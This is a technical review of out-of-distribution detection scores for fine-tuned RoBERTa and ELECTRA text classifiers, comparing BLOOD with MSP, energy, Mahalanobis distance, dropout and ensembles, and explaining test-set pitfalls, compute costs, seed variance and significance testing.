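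| Score | RoBERTa, newsgroups | ELECTRA, newsgroups | RoBERTa, SST to Yelp | ELECTRA, SST to Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOD | 61.6 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 59.4 |
| MSP | 69.5 | 63.2 | 54.3 | 43.0 |
| Entropy | 69.5 | 63.1 | 54.3 | 43.0 |
| Energy | 69.4 | 60.9 | 50.2 | 38.7 |
| Gradient norm | 69.4 | 63.2 | 54.3 | 42.8 |
| ASH-S | 66.5 | 56.9 | 50.5 | 40.7 |
| ReAct | 69.5 | 61.0 | 49.3 | 38.5 |
| Temperature-scaled MSP | 70.6 | 62.5 | 54.2 | 42.6 |
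| Monte Carlo dropout | 68.3 | 62.1 | 48.2 | 38.0 |
| Ensemble | 68.9 | 65.7 | 49.1 | 41.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 72.0 | 64.2 | 59.4 | 39.3 |

On the newsgroups, BLOOD has a lower AUROC than MSP, by eight points on RoBERTa and less than one on ELECTRA. On Yelp, it is the best score for both models, but an AUROC of 62.7% means that more than a third of the pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution texts are in the wrong order. On RoBERTa, it beats the Mahalanobis distance there by 3.3 points, but its standard deviation across seeds is 5.8 points.

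MSP does far worse on these newsgroups than in the benchmark by Baran and colleagues, where it reached 89.8% to 95.7% on the same collection. The most likely reason is the split into even and odd classes. In the usual alphabetical numbering, the even classes include Mac hardware, motorcycles and hockey, and the odd ones include PC hardware, cars and baseball. Rejecting a post about PC hardware after training on Mac hardware is harder than rejecting one about politics after training on computers. Jelenić and colleagues also removed headers, signatures and quotations from the posts, because models easily overfit to them, while Baran and colleagues mention no such cleaning.

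#### Why the Yelp results fall below 50%

Jelenić and colleagues attribute the values below 50% to the SST-trained classifiers doing better on Yelp than on SST. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 94.1% on Yelp and 87.7% on the SST test sentences for RoBERTa, and 95.1% and 88.6% for ELECTRA. Yelp reviews are longer and give more clues to the writer's opinion, so the classifier is often more confident about them. With ELECTRA, a random Yelp review gets a higher MSP than a random SST sentence 57% of the time.

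A high MSP is reasonable here as a measure of whether the prediction is likely to be right. A Yelp review that says the food was cold, the waiter was rude and the bill was wrong is easier to classify than a film critic's ironic sentence. The high score counts as an error only because the experiment defines every Yelp review as something to reject.

Jelenić and colleagues suggest that BLOOD does better because it uses information about how the network encodes a text, while the other methods use only the outputs. This doesn't quite fit the Mahalanobis distance, which also uses the network's representations and reaches only 39.3% on ELECTRA. As expected, BLOOD's scores rise with the degree of shift, from training texts to ID test texts (only slightly higher), then near-OOD texts and far-OOD texts. The low near-OOD AUROCs show how much these groups still overlap.

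### The same pair of datasets, two different results

For a RoBERTa-base classifier trained on SST and tested on Yelp, MSP has an AUROC of 54.3% in one paper and 75.7% in the other. The standard deviation across seeds in the benchmark is 2.2 points, so random variation in training can't plausibly explain a gap of 21 points. The set-ups differ in several ways:

| | Jelenić and colleagues | Baran and colleagues |
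|---|---|---|
| SST training items | 8,544 | 43,221 |
| Kind of item | Whole sentences | Mostly phrases, 9.5 words on average |
| SST test items | 2,210 | 20,000 |
| Yelp test reviews | 2,210 | 20,000 |
| Fine-tuning | Ten epochs | Up to 100 epochs, with early stopping |
| Result on SST test items | F1 of 87.7% | Accuracy of 93.9% |
| MSP, AUROC | 54.3% | 75.7% |
| Energy, AUROC | 50.2% | 75.0% |

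The phrases in SST-2 may matter most, because parts of the same sentence could be in both the training and test sets. The treebank has labels for the phrases inside each sentence as well as for the whole sentence, and most of the 67,349 items in the standard SST-2 training set are phrases. The benchmark's three SST-2 splits total 68,221 items, exactly the size of the standard training and validation sets combined, so Baran and colleagues seem to have pooled the two and split them again. If they split them at random, "a gripping and well-acted thriller" could be in the training set and "well-acted thriller" in the test set. The classifier would then be unusually confident on its ID test items, which would raise the AUROC of MSP. The overlap would also help nearest-neighbour scores, since many test items would have vectors close to a stored one.

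Jelenić and colleagues describe a two-class task but report the sizes of the full treebank, which has 8,544 training and 2,210 test sentences in five classes, including neutral. The usual two-class version drops the neutral sentences, which leaves 6,920 and 1,821. Jelenić and colleagues don't explain what happened to the neutral sentences. The treebank gives each sentence a sentiment score between 0 and 1, and a cut at 0.5 would force every neutral sentence into one of the two classes.

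If that happened, 389 of the 2,210 test sentences (17.6%) have no clear sentiment. A classifier that gets 94% of the clear sentences right and guesses on the neutral ones would be about 86% accurate, close to the reported 87.7%. But a smaller training set could also explain the lower accuracy, so anyone reproducing the experiment should check how the published code assigns the labels.

Neutral test sentences would lower the AUROC, because the classifier gives them low-confidence predictions and MSP therefore ranks them as OOD. But they can't explain the whole gap between the papers. Even if every neutral sentence scored higher than every Yelp review, the AUROC on the remaining sentences would be 54.3 / 0.824, or 65.9%, which is still ten points below the benchmark's figure.

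A small experiment could narrow this down. One could compute the AUROC of a phrase-trained classifier against Yelp three times, using phrases, whole sentences and neutral sentences in turn as the ID test texts. One would first have to remove any phrases or sentences that overlap with the training set.

### Checks before trusting a test set

An AUROC far from 50% shows that a score differs between two sets of texts, but the difference may be unrelated to the shift the experiment is meant to test. Five checks catch the most common problems.

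1. Use the number of words as a score and report its AUROC. If it reaches 95%, a sophisticated score that reaches 97% has shown very little. Then repeat the test on ID and OOD texts of similar length. Cutting long reviews to ten words is a poor substitute, because the cut makes fragments that are unusual in their own right. Length can also work against a score, as it does when long Yelp reviews make the classifier more confident.

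2. Give both sets the same formatting. The common SST-2 files are in lower case with spaces before punctuation marks, while Yelp reviews have ordinary capitals and IMDb reviews contain HTML line breaks. RoBERTa's tokeniser keeps capitals and the standard ELECTRA tokeniser removes them, so the same flaw can affect the two models differently. If the AUROC drops sharply after both sets go through the same clean-up, the score was partly detecting the file format.

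3. Remove duplicates within and between the training and test sets, including phrases cut from the same sentence. Jelenić and colleagues did this for exact duplicates in the patent and film-genre data, and removed posts that occurred in both the training and test parts of 20 Newsgroups. An exact copy of a training text has a nearest-neighbour distance of 0. If a score's true AUROC is 80% and a tenth of the ID test texts are copies, the measured AUROC is about 82%.

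4. Look for overlap with the pretraining data. RoBERTa's pretraining corpus includes a large collection of news articles, so it may contain some of the stories behind both the ID and the OOD headlines. If only one of the two sets was in the corpus, a score may detect familiarity from pretraining and not from fine-tuning. One remedy is to test on texts written after the model's release. The HuffPost headlines run from 2012 to 2022, so the later ones could supply both sets.

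5. Read a sample of the OOD texts and ask whether any of the known labels would be right. The One Billion Word Benchmark, which Jelenić and colleagues use as OOD text for all eight of their main tasks, consists of news sentences. One of those tasks is to sort news into world, sports, business and science. A sentence about a football match is then OOD by source but has a perfectly good label.

The last problem limits the AUROC of any score when the two sets also share a source. Suppose a fifth of the held-out headlines could just as well have appeared under one of the known topics, such as a story about a senator's divorce that an editor filed under "divorce" rather than "politics". No score can separate these headlines from ID headlines, so the AUROC on them is 50% on average. A score that separates the rest perfectly therefore reaches only 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90%. In general, if a share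 s of the OOD texts is indistinguishable from ID texts, the highest possible AUROC is 1 − s/2.

*How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites an impossibility theorem for the case where ID and OOD data may overlap. No learning algorithm can then guarantee detection close to the best possible for every distribution, and making the transformer wider doesn't help. Measuring the overlap in a particular test set takes human readers. Two people could label 200 OOD texts with the known classes plus "none of these" and report how many got a known label. For a semantic-shift test, AUROC is best reported both with and without those texts.

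## Running a fair comparison: baselines, cost, seeds and significance

With the test sets chosen, one score can still beat another because of a difference in training, tuning or luck. The following protocol guards against each:

1. Fine-tune the classifier, save its weights and compute every single-pass score from the same saved copy.
2. If a method changes the classifier, check that its ID accuracy matches that of the others.
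3. Sort the methods into black-box, white-box and open-box, and include standard baselines from each group.
4. Choose all settings without using the OOD texts of the test.
5. Repeat the fine-tuning with at least five random seeds.
6. Report the mean AUROC and its standard deviation over the seeds.
7. Test the differences that matter for the question, and report their size as well as the p-value.

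### The classifier and the baselines

For a fair comparison, all methods should share a training schedule or a stopping rule, even if their accuracy is equal. In Uppaal and colleagues' IMDb test, extra epochs lowered the AUROC but barely changed accuracy.

Jelenić and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and ELECTRA with the same learning rate and number of epochs. The models' F1 scores differ by at most 1.3 points on any of the eight tasks, so unequal accuracy is unlikely to explain a large gap in OOD detection between them.

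| Access | Baselines |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Negative MSP and entropy, plus energy if the outputs include logits |
| White-box | Monte Carlo dropout and a gradient norm |
| Open-box | Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours, temperature scaling and an ensemble |

Comparing methods within a row helps someone with a given level of access choose among them, while comparing across rows shows how much extra access improves detection. Jelenić and colleagues include open-box methods only as a reference point, because BLOOD does not need the training data.

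### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on at test time, so each run zeroes a random share of the activations, often 10%, and scales up the others to compensate. The score takes three steps:

1. Run the text through the classifier T times with a new random dropout mask each time, and store the class probabilities q₁ to q_T.
2. Average the probabilities to get q̄.
3. Use the entropy H(q̄) as the OOD score, or the mutual information H(q̄) − (1/T) Σ H(q_t).

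Each mask produces a slightly different classifier. The usual justification for using these classifiers is that together they approximate Bayesian inference, which would average over all the weight settings that fit the training data.

Suppose three runs on the patent abstract give "positive" probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, while all three runs on a mixed film review give 0.70.

| Text | Average probability | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the runs | Mutual information |
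|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent abstract | 0.83 | 0.456 | 0.351 | 0.105 |
| Mixed review | 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |

Entropy ranks the review as more out-of-distribution, but mutual information ranks the abstract higher because the model's predictions for it vary from mask to mask. Both scores use the same runs, so a comparison can report both without extra runs. Jelenić and colleagues report the entropy version.

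A common programming error is to leave the whole model in evaluation mode, which switches dropout off. All T runs are then identical, so the method returns the ordinary entropy but uses T times the compute. The error can be detected by checking whether the mutual information is zero for every text.

The evidence for Monte Carlo dropout is mixed. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) compares uncertainty methods on the task of telling complex sentences from simple ones in several languages. Dropout did well throughout, while softmax-based scores were competitive on in-domain text in well-resourced languages but less reliable with little data or under domain shift. But on SST-2 with RoBERTa, Jelenić and colleagues found that dropout had a lower AUROC (68.3%) than MSP (71.7%).

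Studies may disagree partly because they use different scores. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Probabilistic Novelty Detection in Text Classification*, Van Landeghem, Blaschko and colleagues applied Monte Carlo dropout to convolutional networks for news topics and sentiment. They found that Bayesian quantities underestimated uncertainty and that predictive entropy performed best. Mutual information is in theory the better measure of how much predictions vary across dropout masks, but it helps only if they vary enough on OOD texts.

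### Ensembles from one checkpoint

An ensemble uses the same formulas, with separately trained models in place of dropout masks. Its strength depends on the models making different predictions for unfamiliar texts. If all five models assign the patent abstract a 0.98 probability of being "positive", the average is still 0.98 and the mutual information is 0.

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained checkpoint start out nearly identical. In RoBERTa, only the dense and output layers of the two-class head start from different random values. These layers have about 592,000 weights, less than 0.5% of the model's 125 million. Fine-tuning then makes small adjustments to the model's weights, using the training examples in a different random order for each model. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that this similarity is why their ensembles had less of an advantage than those in earlier work, where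 every weight started from a random value.

The explanation fits Chen and colleagues' result that an ensemble of five fine-tuned models detected background shift hardly better than one model. However, models with similar weights can still behave differently on OOD texts, because the training loss doesn't constrain their predictions there. On the task of telling subjective from objective text, MSP's AUROC had a standard deviation of 8.5 points between seeds, so these models did differ. Computing how often the ensemble members disagree on the class of an OOD text would be a more direct check.

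Van Landeghem, Blaschko and colleagues (2022) tested ensembles and dropout on a larger scale in *Benchmarking Scalable Predictive Uncertainty in Text Classification*. In his later thesis presentation, *Intelligent Automation for AI-Driven Document Understanding* (2024), Van Landeghem counts six datasets, two architectures (convolutional networks and pretrained transformers), 28 uncertainty methods and five seeds.

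The best method combined an ensemble with concrete dropout, which learns the dropout rate during training. According to the abstract on Van Landeghem's website, this combination did best even with a smaller ensemble. The two techniques plausibly complement each other because separate training runs reach different solutions and dropout adds variation around each one. The results also showed that the dropout rate needs tuning for each task, so a comparison that uses the library's default rate may underrate Monte Carlo dropout.

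The same abstract describes pretrained transformers as "severely" underperforming when the OOD texts come from new classes. However, *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2022), which trained models on samples of different sizes in three languages, found that pretrained models and ensembles gave the best uncertainty estimates overall. It also found that the estimates sometimes got worse with more training data. A ranking of methods at one training-set size may therefore not hold at another, so a fair comparison should train every method on the same data.

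#### Pruning attention heads to create an ensemble

Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, create varied ensemble members from a single trained model. Each transformer layer has several attention heads, which combine information from different tokens in parallel. Their method, Hydra Ensembles, copies the model several times and removes different heads from each copy. It then merges the copies into one network, keeping each copy's remaining heads separate and averaging the weights of the feed-forward layers. A single run returns every member's predictions.

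Hydra Ensembles reportedly match or surpass ordinary ensembles in uncertainty estimation at close to the speed of one model, on image tasks and on text classification with BERT. The speed comes from running the members in parallel. The feed-forward layers still process a separate set of vectors for each member, so the total number of calculations grows with the number of members. A comparison should state whether "cost" means time on a particular machine or the number of calculations.

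Removing heads carelessly can damage the uncertainty estimates even when accuracy stays high. Gabetni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, pruning increases the loss more on noisy data than on clean data. One assumption is that the weight change does not point in a direction that would reduce the loss on noisy data. They recommend fine-tuning the members after ordinary pruning. When validation data for uncertainty is available, they instead use it to choose which heads to keep. Those validation texts need to come from a different source than the test's OOD texts, or the choice of heads will be biased towards the test data.

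### What each score costs

The table shows the settings that Jelenić and colleagues used. A "product" is one of the Jacobian-vector products in BLOOD's estimator.

| Method | Work for each text | What to train and store |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, entropy, energy | 1 pass | 1 model |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1 pass and the distances to the class means | 1 model, class means and covariance |
| Ensemble | 5 passes | 5 models |
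| Monte Carlo dropout | 30 passes | 1 model |
| BLOOD_L | 1 pass and 50 products for one layer | 1 model |
| BLOOD_M | 1 pass and 50 products for every layer | 1 model |

BLOOD is a single-pass score, but it takes considerably more compute than a plain forward pass. Each Jacobian-vector product takes roughly as much work as evaluating the layer once or twice. For BLOOD_L, 50 products therefore add as much work as 50 to 100 layer evaluations, or four to eight passes through a 12-layer model. BLOOD_M multiplies this by the number of layers, so it takes more compute than 30 dropout runs. A careful implementation can reduce the work for both, because BLOOD needs derivatives only for the first-token vector.

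In *ALIEN*, Zabolotnyi, Makarov and colleagues (2025) timed several scores, in milliseconds per batch, while testing a method that retrains a copy of the output layer to predict the classifier's errors.

| Score | RoBERTa | ELECTRA | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Marginal Mahalanobis | 44.65 | 45.18 | 5,183.80 |
| Mahalanobis | 56.57 | 61.32 | 7,524.40 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 101.64 | 103.72 | 12,728.23 |

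Entropy takes the same time for ELECTRA as for LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with more than 60 times as many parameters, so the times evidently cover only the work after the forward pass. They do not mean that a complete system runs about 2,000 times slower with the Mahalanobis distance.

Much of the measured time may also be avoidable. LLaMA-2-7B's vectors have 4,096 components, 5.3 times as many as RoBERTa's, so its covariance matrix has 28 times as many entries, but computing the Mahalanobis distance takes 133 times as long. Inverting the covariance matrix for every batch would explain this, since inversion time grows roughly with the cube of the dimension, and 5.3 cubed is about 150.

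The Mahalanobis distance adds very little computation to classifying a text if the covariance matrix is inverted once, before testing. The stored result can then rescale each new vector so that the Mahalanobis distance becomes an ordinary Euclidean one. For RoBERTa, this rescaling takes at most 590,000 multiplications per text, compared with about 8.5 billion for a forward pass on 100 tokens.

Repeated training often takes more compute than any other part of a comparison. Fine-tuning two models on eight tasks with five seeds requires 80 runs. Measuring the spread of a five-model ensemble over five repeats, without reusing members, requires 25 models for each task. Jelenić and colleagues' experiments took just under three weeks on two RTX 3090 graphics cards.

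### Tuning without the test data

ReAct needs a percentile for its cap, nearest neighbours need a value of k, and BLOOD needs a choice of layers. If researchers choose these settings by their AUROC on the test, the result will be too optimistic. Suppose ReAct has these AUROCs with two different caps:

| Cap | Tweets as OOD | Image captions as OOD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 80 | 70 | 75 |
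| 70th percentile | 74 | 78 | 76 |
| Best cap for each set | 80 | 78 | 79 |

The last row overstates either detector's performance by three points, because a deployed system has only one cap and cannot predict whether the next OOD text will be a tweet or a caption.

The two versions of BLOOD show the same effect with real results. Over the eight tasks with RoBERTa, MSP has a mean AUROC of 78.5%, BLOOD_M 75.0% and BLOOD_L 80.6%. Picking the better version of BLOOD for each task after seeing the results would raise its mean to 84.3% and its lead over MSP from 2.1 to 5.9 points. Jelenić and colleagues had a reason to expect the last layer to work better, and they used only BLOOD_L after the main experiment. Anyone reproducing the work should choose the version before looking at the test results.

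The open-box variant of BLOOD learns its layer weights from 5% of the ID and OOD test texts. It fits roughly a dozen weights on about 110 texts of each kind for SST-2 and only 25 of each kind for TREC.

Including the texts used to fit the regression in the final AUROC would inflate it slightly. About 10% of all ID–OOD pairs would contain at least one of these texts. Even if the regression ranked all of those pairs correctly, a true AUROC of 80% would rise only to about 82%. Removing the 5% of texts used for fitting from the test set avoids this.

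The OOD texts for fitting and testing still come from the same corpus of news sentences, which is a more serious problem. The regression may learn which layers separate patents from news, and those layers may be useless for separating patents from recipes. In effect, the task has become ordinary classification with labelled examples of patents and news.

A better test would fit the weights on one OOD source and measure AUROC on another. The baselines should also get the same data. A simple classifier on RoBERTa's representations could be trained with the 110 labelled news sentences to separate SST-2 from news, and it may well beat any OOD score. If the open-box variant cannot beat that classifier on a new OOD source, its learned layer weights add little.

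### Two sources of error

The AUROC in an experiment depends on which texts are in the test set and which random seed was used to train the classifier. Reducing both sources of error requires a larger test set and more seeds, because neither can substitute for the other.

#### Which texts were sampled

The paired bootstrap estimates the sampling error in the difference between two scores. It starts from the two scores of every test text, both computed with one trained classifier:

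1. Draw ID texts at random with replacement until the sample has as many as the original test set. Do the same for OOD texts.
2. Compute both AUROCs on this sample and record the difference.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Each round must evaluate both scores on the same sample. A hard sample often lowers both AUROCs, and subtracting one from the other removes this shared variation. If several test texts come from the same review or forum thread, each round should draw whole reviews or threads, because texts from the same source are not independent.

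The DeLong test estimates the same error without resampling. For each OOD text, it finds the share of ID texts that score lower. For each ID text, it finds the share of OOD texts that score higher. Ties count as half. The variance of the AUROC is approximately

(variance of the OOD texts' shares) / n_OOD + (variance of the ID texts' shares) / n_ID.

In the earlier example with four texts of each kind, the OOD texts' shares are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 1, with a variance of 0.0456. The ID texts' shares are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.375, with a variance of 0.0872. The formula gives a variance of 0.0332 for the AUROC, so the AUROC of 78.1% has a standard error of 18 points.

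To compare two scores, the test subtracts one score's share from the other's for each text and uses the variances of these differences to estimate the standard error of the difference in AUROC. Dividing the difference in AUROC by this standard error gives a z-value, and a value beyond ±1.96 means p < 0.05 in a two-sided test. The approximation is unreliable with only four texts per group but works well with hundreds.

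For MSP on SST-2, with 2,210 texts of each kind and an AUROC near 72%, the sampling error is about 0.8 points by a standard approximation. With 500 texts of each kind, it would be about 1.6 points.

#### Which seed trained the classifier

The table shows the standard deviation of the AUROC over five seeds, in points, for RoBERTa in the experiments of Jelenić and colleagues.

| Score | SST-2 | Subjectivity | AG News | Amazon |
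|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 1.4 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| BLOOD_L | 9.7 | 7.3 | 8.9 | 1.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.2 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Ensemble | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

Three column headings for these values are out of order in the paper's appendix. Judging by the means in the main results, the column headed "MSP" contains the energy score, "ENT" contains MSP and "EGY" contains entropy.

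On SST-2, BLOOD_L has a mean AUROC of 72.8%, 1.1 points above MSP. Its standard deviation over five runs is 9.7 points, so the mean has a standard error of 4.3 points and the lead could easily be due to chance. A study with a single seed could have found BLOOD_L far ahead of MSP or far behind it.

Averaging over seeds also hides how much AUROC varies between them, which matters because a user normally deploys only one classifier. If two scores have the same mean AUROC, the one with the smaller spread is the safer choice, unless the user has OOD texts to check the classifier on before deploying it.

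The symbol "±" can stand for either source of error. In their tables, Jelenić and colleagues use it for the spread over seeds, while Zabolotnyi and colleagues use it for the spread over 20 bootstrap samples. Zabolotnyi and colleagues report the AUROC of entropy at separating correct from incorrect predictions with a spread of 0.9 points on 1,043 sentences from CoLA, a grammaticality dataset, and 0.2 points on 25,000 IMDb reviews. These small bootstrap spreads do not show that the result would hold after retraining.

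Resampling both seeds and texts in each bootstrap round gives an interval that includes the error from both. With only five seeds, this underestimates the seed part of the variance by about 20% on average, so the interval is somewhat too narrow.

BLOOD uses random vectors at test time and Monte Carlo dropout uses random dropout masks, so their scores vary even when the classifier is fixed. Repeating the scoring on one saved classifier measures this variation separately.

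### Testing five runs against five

Jelenić and colleagues compare each version of BLOOD with MSP using a one-sided Mann–Whitney U test. The test counts pairs in the same way as AUROC, but it compares the AUROCs of training runs instead of the scores of texts. Five runs for each score give 25 pairs, and the test counts how many have a higher AUROC for MSP than for BLOOD.

Ten different AUROCs can be split into two groups of five in 10! / (5! × 5!) = 252 ways. If the two scores are equally good and the runs are independent, all 252 splits are equally likely. Only one puts all five BLOOD runs above all five MSP runs, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/252, or 0.004.

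| Pairs that go the wrong way | Orderings with this many or fewer | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 19 | 0.075 |

In a one-sided test, p is below 0.05 only if at most four of the 25 pairs contradict the predicted order. A two-sided test doubles the p-values, so it allows only two. Three runs for each score can be ordered in only 20 ways, so the lowest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05, even with perfect separation.

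The p-value measures how consistently one method beats the other, not by how much. If every BLOOD run beats every MSP run, p is 0.004 whether the gap is 0.1 points or 20.

#### When to pair the runs by seed

The Mann–Whitney test treats all ten AUROCs as independent, but two scores computed from the same five classifiers are both affected by differences between seeds. Suppose MSP has AUROCs of 62, 68, 75, 80 and 86, and another score is exactly two points higher for every seed. MSP is higher in ten of the 25 pairs that the Mann–Whitney test compares, which gives p = 0.35. A sign test compares the two scores only on the same classifier. The new score is higher in all five comparisons, which gives p = 1/2⁵, or 0.031.

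Pairing helps when the AUROCs of the two scores rise and fall together, but it helps little when one varies much more than the other. On SST-2 with RoBERTa, the AUROC has a standard deviation of 9.7 points for BLOOD_L and 1.4 for MSP, so the difference between the two AUROCs has a standard deviation of at least 8.3 points, even if the two are perfectly correlated.

With five seeds, a sign test can reach significance only if one method wins on every seed, since four wins out of five give a one-sided p of 0.19. A paired t-test can be more sensitive because it uses the size of each difference, but with so few seeds it relies on the differences being roughly normal. Adding seeds is safer. With ten seeds, nine wins give a one-sided p of 0.011.

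Using the same seed number does not pair a RoBERTa run with an ELECTRA run, because the two models have different weights. An unpaired test is therefore appropriate for comparing them.

#### Chance wins

Testing two versions of BLOOD against MSP on eight tasks with two models makes 32 tests. If BLOOD were no better than MSP, each test would have a 4.8% chance of giving p below 0.05. Chance alone would then produce about 1.5 significant results on average, and if the tests were independent, the probability of at least one would be 79%.

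The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/32, or 0.0016. A comparison of five runs against five cannot reach this threshold, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.004. Six runs against six can, because there are 924 possible orderings and the smallest p-value is 0.0011. Another solution is to name one main comparison in advance, such as BLOOD_L against MSP averaged over all tasks, and treat the others as exploratory.

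Highlighting the best uncertainty score in each column produces some winners by chance, even if no significance test is run. Suppose ten scores have the same true AUROC, and each mean over five seeds has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. On average, the highest mean will be about 1.4 points above the true value. This gap is smaller when all the scores are computed from the same classifiers, because they share part of the error.

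Counting wins across tasks gives some protection against lucky seeds, since a lucky seed on one task does not help on another. If two scores are equally good and the tasks are independent, a particular one has a 3.5% chance of winning at least seven of eight tasks and a 14.5% chance of winning at least six. But the eight tasks of Jelenić and colleagues are not fully independent, because they all take their OOD texts from the same news corpus. A score that happens to detect news sentences well would have an advantage on every task, and running more seeds would not reveal it.

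## Reading a results table: eight tasks, RoBERTa and ELECTRA

In their main experiment, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, Jelenić and colleagues compare twelve scores on eight tasks with both models. The OOD texts are always news sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark. The table gives the mean AUROC over five seeds, in per cent, for seven of the scores. BLOOD_M averages over the layers, and BLOOD_L uses only the last transformation. A dagger marks a BLOOD value that is significantly higher than MSP's (p < 0.05, one-sided Mann–Whitney test). The rows of means are averages of the eight values above them and do not appear in the paper.

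| Task (classes) | MSP | Energy | ASH-S | ReAct | BLOOD_M | BLOOD_L | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RoBERTa** | | | | | | | |
| SST-2 (2) | 71.7 | 71.6 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 50.6 | 72.8 | 85.4 |
| Subjectivity (2) | 74.6 | 75.8 | 79.3 | 73.3 | 52.0 | 74.7 | 93.5 |
| AG News (4) | 73.6 | 76.4 | 72.5 | 77.1 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 82.6 |
| TREC (6) | 96.2 | 96.3 | 90.4 | 96.1 | 69.6 | 95.3 | 96.7 |
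| BigPatent (9) | 70.2 | 85.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | 87.2† | 89.5† | 97.4 |
| Amazon (12) | 89.1 | 92.4 | 91.4 | 92.7 | 91.4† | 93.2† | 98.4 |
| Film genres (15) | 75.0 | 86.5 | 81.6 | 87.3 | 88.2† | 85.2† | 95.1 |
| 20 Newsgroups (20) | 77.5 | 82.7 | 77.7 | 83.2 | 83.5† | 72.0 | 90.7 |
| *Mean (arithmetic)* | *78.5* | *83.4* | *80.3* | *83.2* | *75.0* | *80.6* | *92.5* |
| **ELECTRA** | | | | | | | |
| SST-2 (2) | 73.8 | 72.0 | 67.9 | 71.2 | 74.4 | 78.1† | 78.9 |
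| Subjectivity (2) | 78.2 | 70.5 | 75.1 | 68.3 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 81.6 |
| AG News (4) | 76.8 | 79.8 | 78.0 | 79.5 | 65.7 | 80.3 | 86.1 |
| TREC (6) | 97.3 | 97.5 | 90.2 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 98.9† | 97.5 |
| BigPatent (9) | 78.6 | 84.6 | 79.8 | 85.3 | 86.1† | 96.7† | 98.3 |
| Amazon (12) | 87.7 | 90.6 | 84.0 | 91.0 | 84.6 | 91.7† | 95.5 |
| Film genres (15) | 73.8 | 80.4 | 71.8 | 81.2 | 80.5 | 90.6† | 93.0 |
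| 20 Newsgroups (20) | 76.5 | 80.8 | 74.5 | 81.0 | 77.6 | 82.5† | 89.1 |
| *Mean (arithmetic)* | *80.3* | *82.0* | *77.7* | *81.9* | *80.0* | *87.0* | *90.0* |

For RoBERTa on BigPatent, the MSP value of 70.2 means that the classifier is less confident about the news sentence than about the patent summary in about 70% of random pairs. Its F1 score on this task is only 64%. The classifier is unsure about many of the patent summaries, so MSP ranks them as OOD.

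MSP's AUROC is only 74.6% on the subjectivity task, and low accuracy can't be the cause, because RoBERTa's F1 there is 96%. A likely reason is that the label "objective" fits most news sentences, so the classifier's high confidence in that label is justified. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't depend on confidence and reaches 93.5% on the same task.

### What the averages hide

The Mahalanobis distance has the highest mean on both models. For someone without training data, the best choice depends on the model. Energy has the higher mean on RoBERTa (83.4%, against 80.6% for BLOOD_L), and BLOOD_L has the higher mean on ELECTRA (87.0%, against 82.0% for energy). BLOOD_L beats energy on three of the eight RoBERTa tasks and on all eight ELECTRA tasks.

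The means of the remaining five scores, again by arithmetic, put energy's results in perspective:

| Score | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| Gradient norm | 78.7 | 79.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 30 passes | 80.0 | 81.5 |
| Ensemble of five models | 81.6 | 82.9 |
| Temperature-scaled MSP | 83.0 | 82.8 |

The energy score needs only one forward pass, yet its average AUROC is higher than Monte Carlo dropout's on both models. The ensemble has a higher average than energy only on ELECTRA, by less than a point.

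On RoBERTa, BLOOD_L's average AUROC is lower than energy's only because of two tasks. It trails energy by 14 points on AG News and by 11 on 20 Newsgroups, but over the other six tasks it averages 85.1% to energy's 84.7%. BLOOD_M does well on those two tasks but is close to chance on SST-2 and subjectivity. A user with no OOD texts to test on cannot tell which version will fail on a new task.

TREC adds little to the comparison. With RoBERTa, ten of the twelve scores have AUROCs between 95.3% and 96.9%, and the TREC test set has only 500 questions.

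### Does BLOOD outperform comparable methods?

In their abstract, Jelenić and colleagues write that BLOOD "outperforms methods with comparable resource requirements", here meaning the black-box and white-box scores. Their case is strongest when the user has a fine-tuned ELECTRA classifier but not its training data. BLOOD_L beats MSP on seven of the eight ELECTRA tasks, by 18 AUROC points on BigPatent and 17 on film genres. On average, it comes within three points of the Mahalanobis distance, which needs the training texts.

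A version of BLOOD has the highest AUROC of all black-box and white-box scores in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and task, but BLOOD is the only method with two versions in the comparison. BLOOD_L alone wins ten combinations, seven on ELECTRA and three on RoBERTa. Without BLOOD_M, energy would have the highest AUROC on the film-genre and newsgroup tasks with RoBERTa.

The daggers should also be read with care. The 32 tests produced 14 of them, far more than the one or two expected by chance. But they all mark comparisons with MSP, which has the lowest mean on RoBERTa of any black-box or white-box score except BLOOD_M. On BigPatent, energy beats MSP by 15.7 points, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 0.8 points, so energy would almost certainly get a dagger there too.

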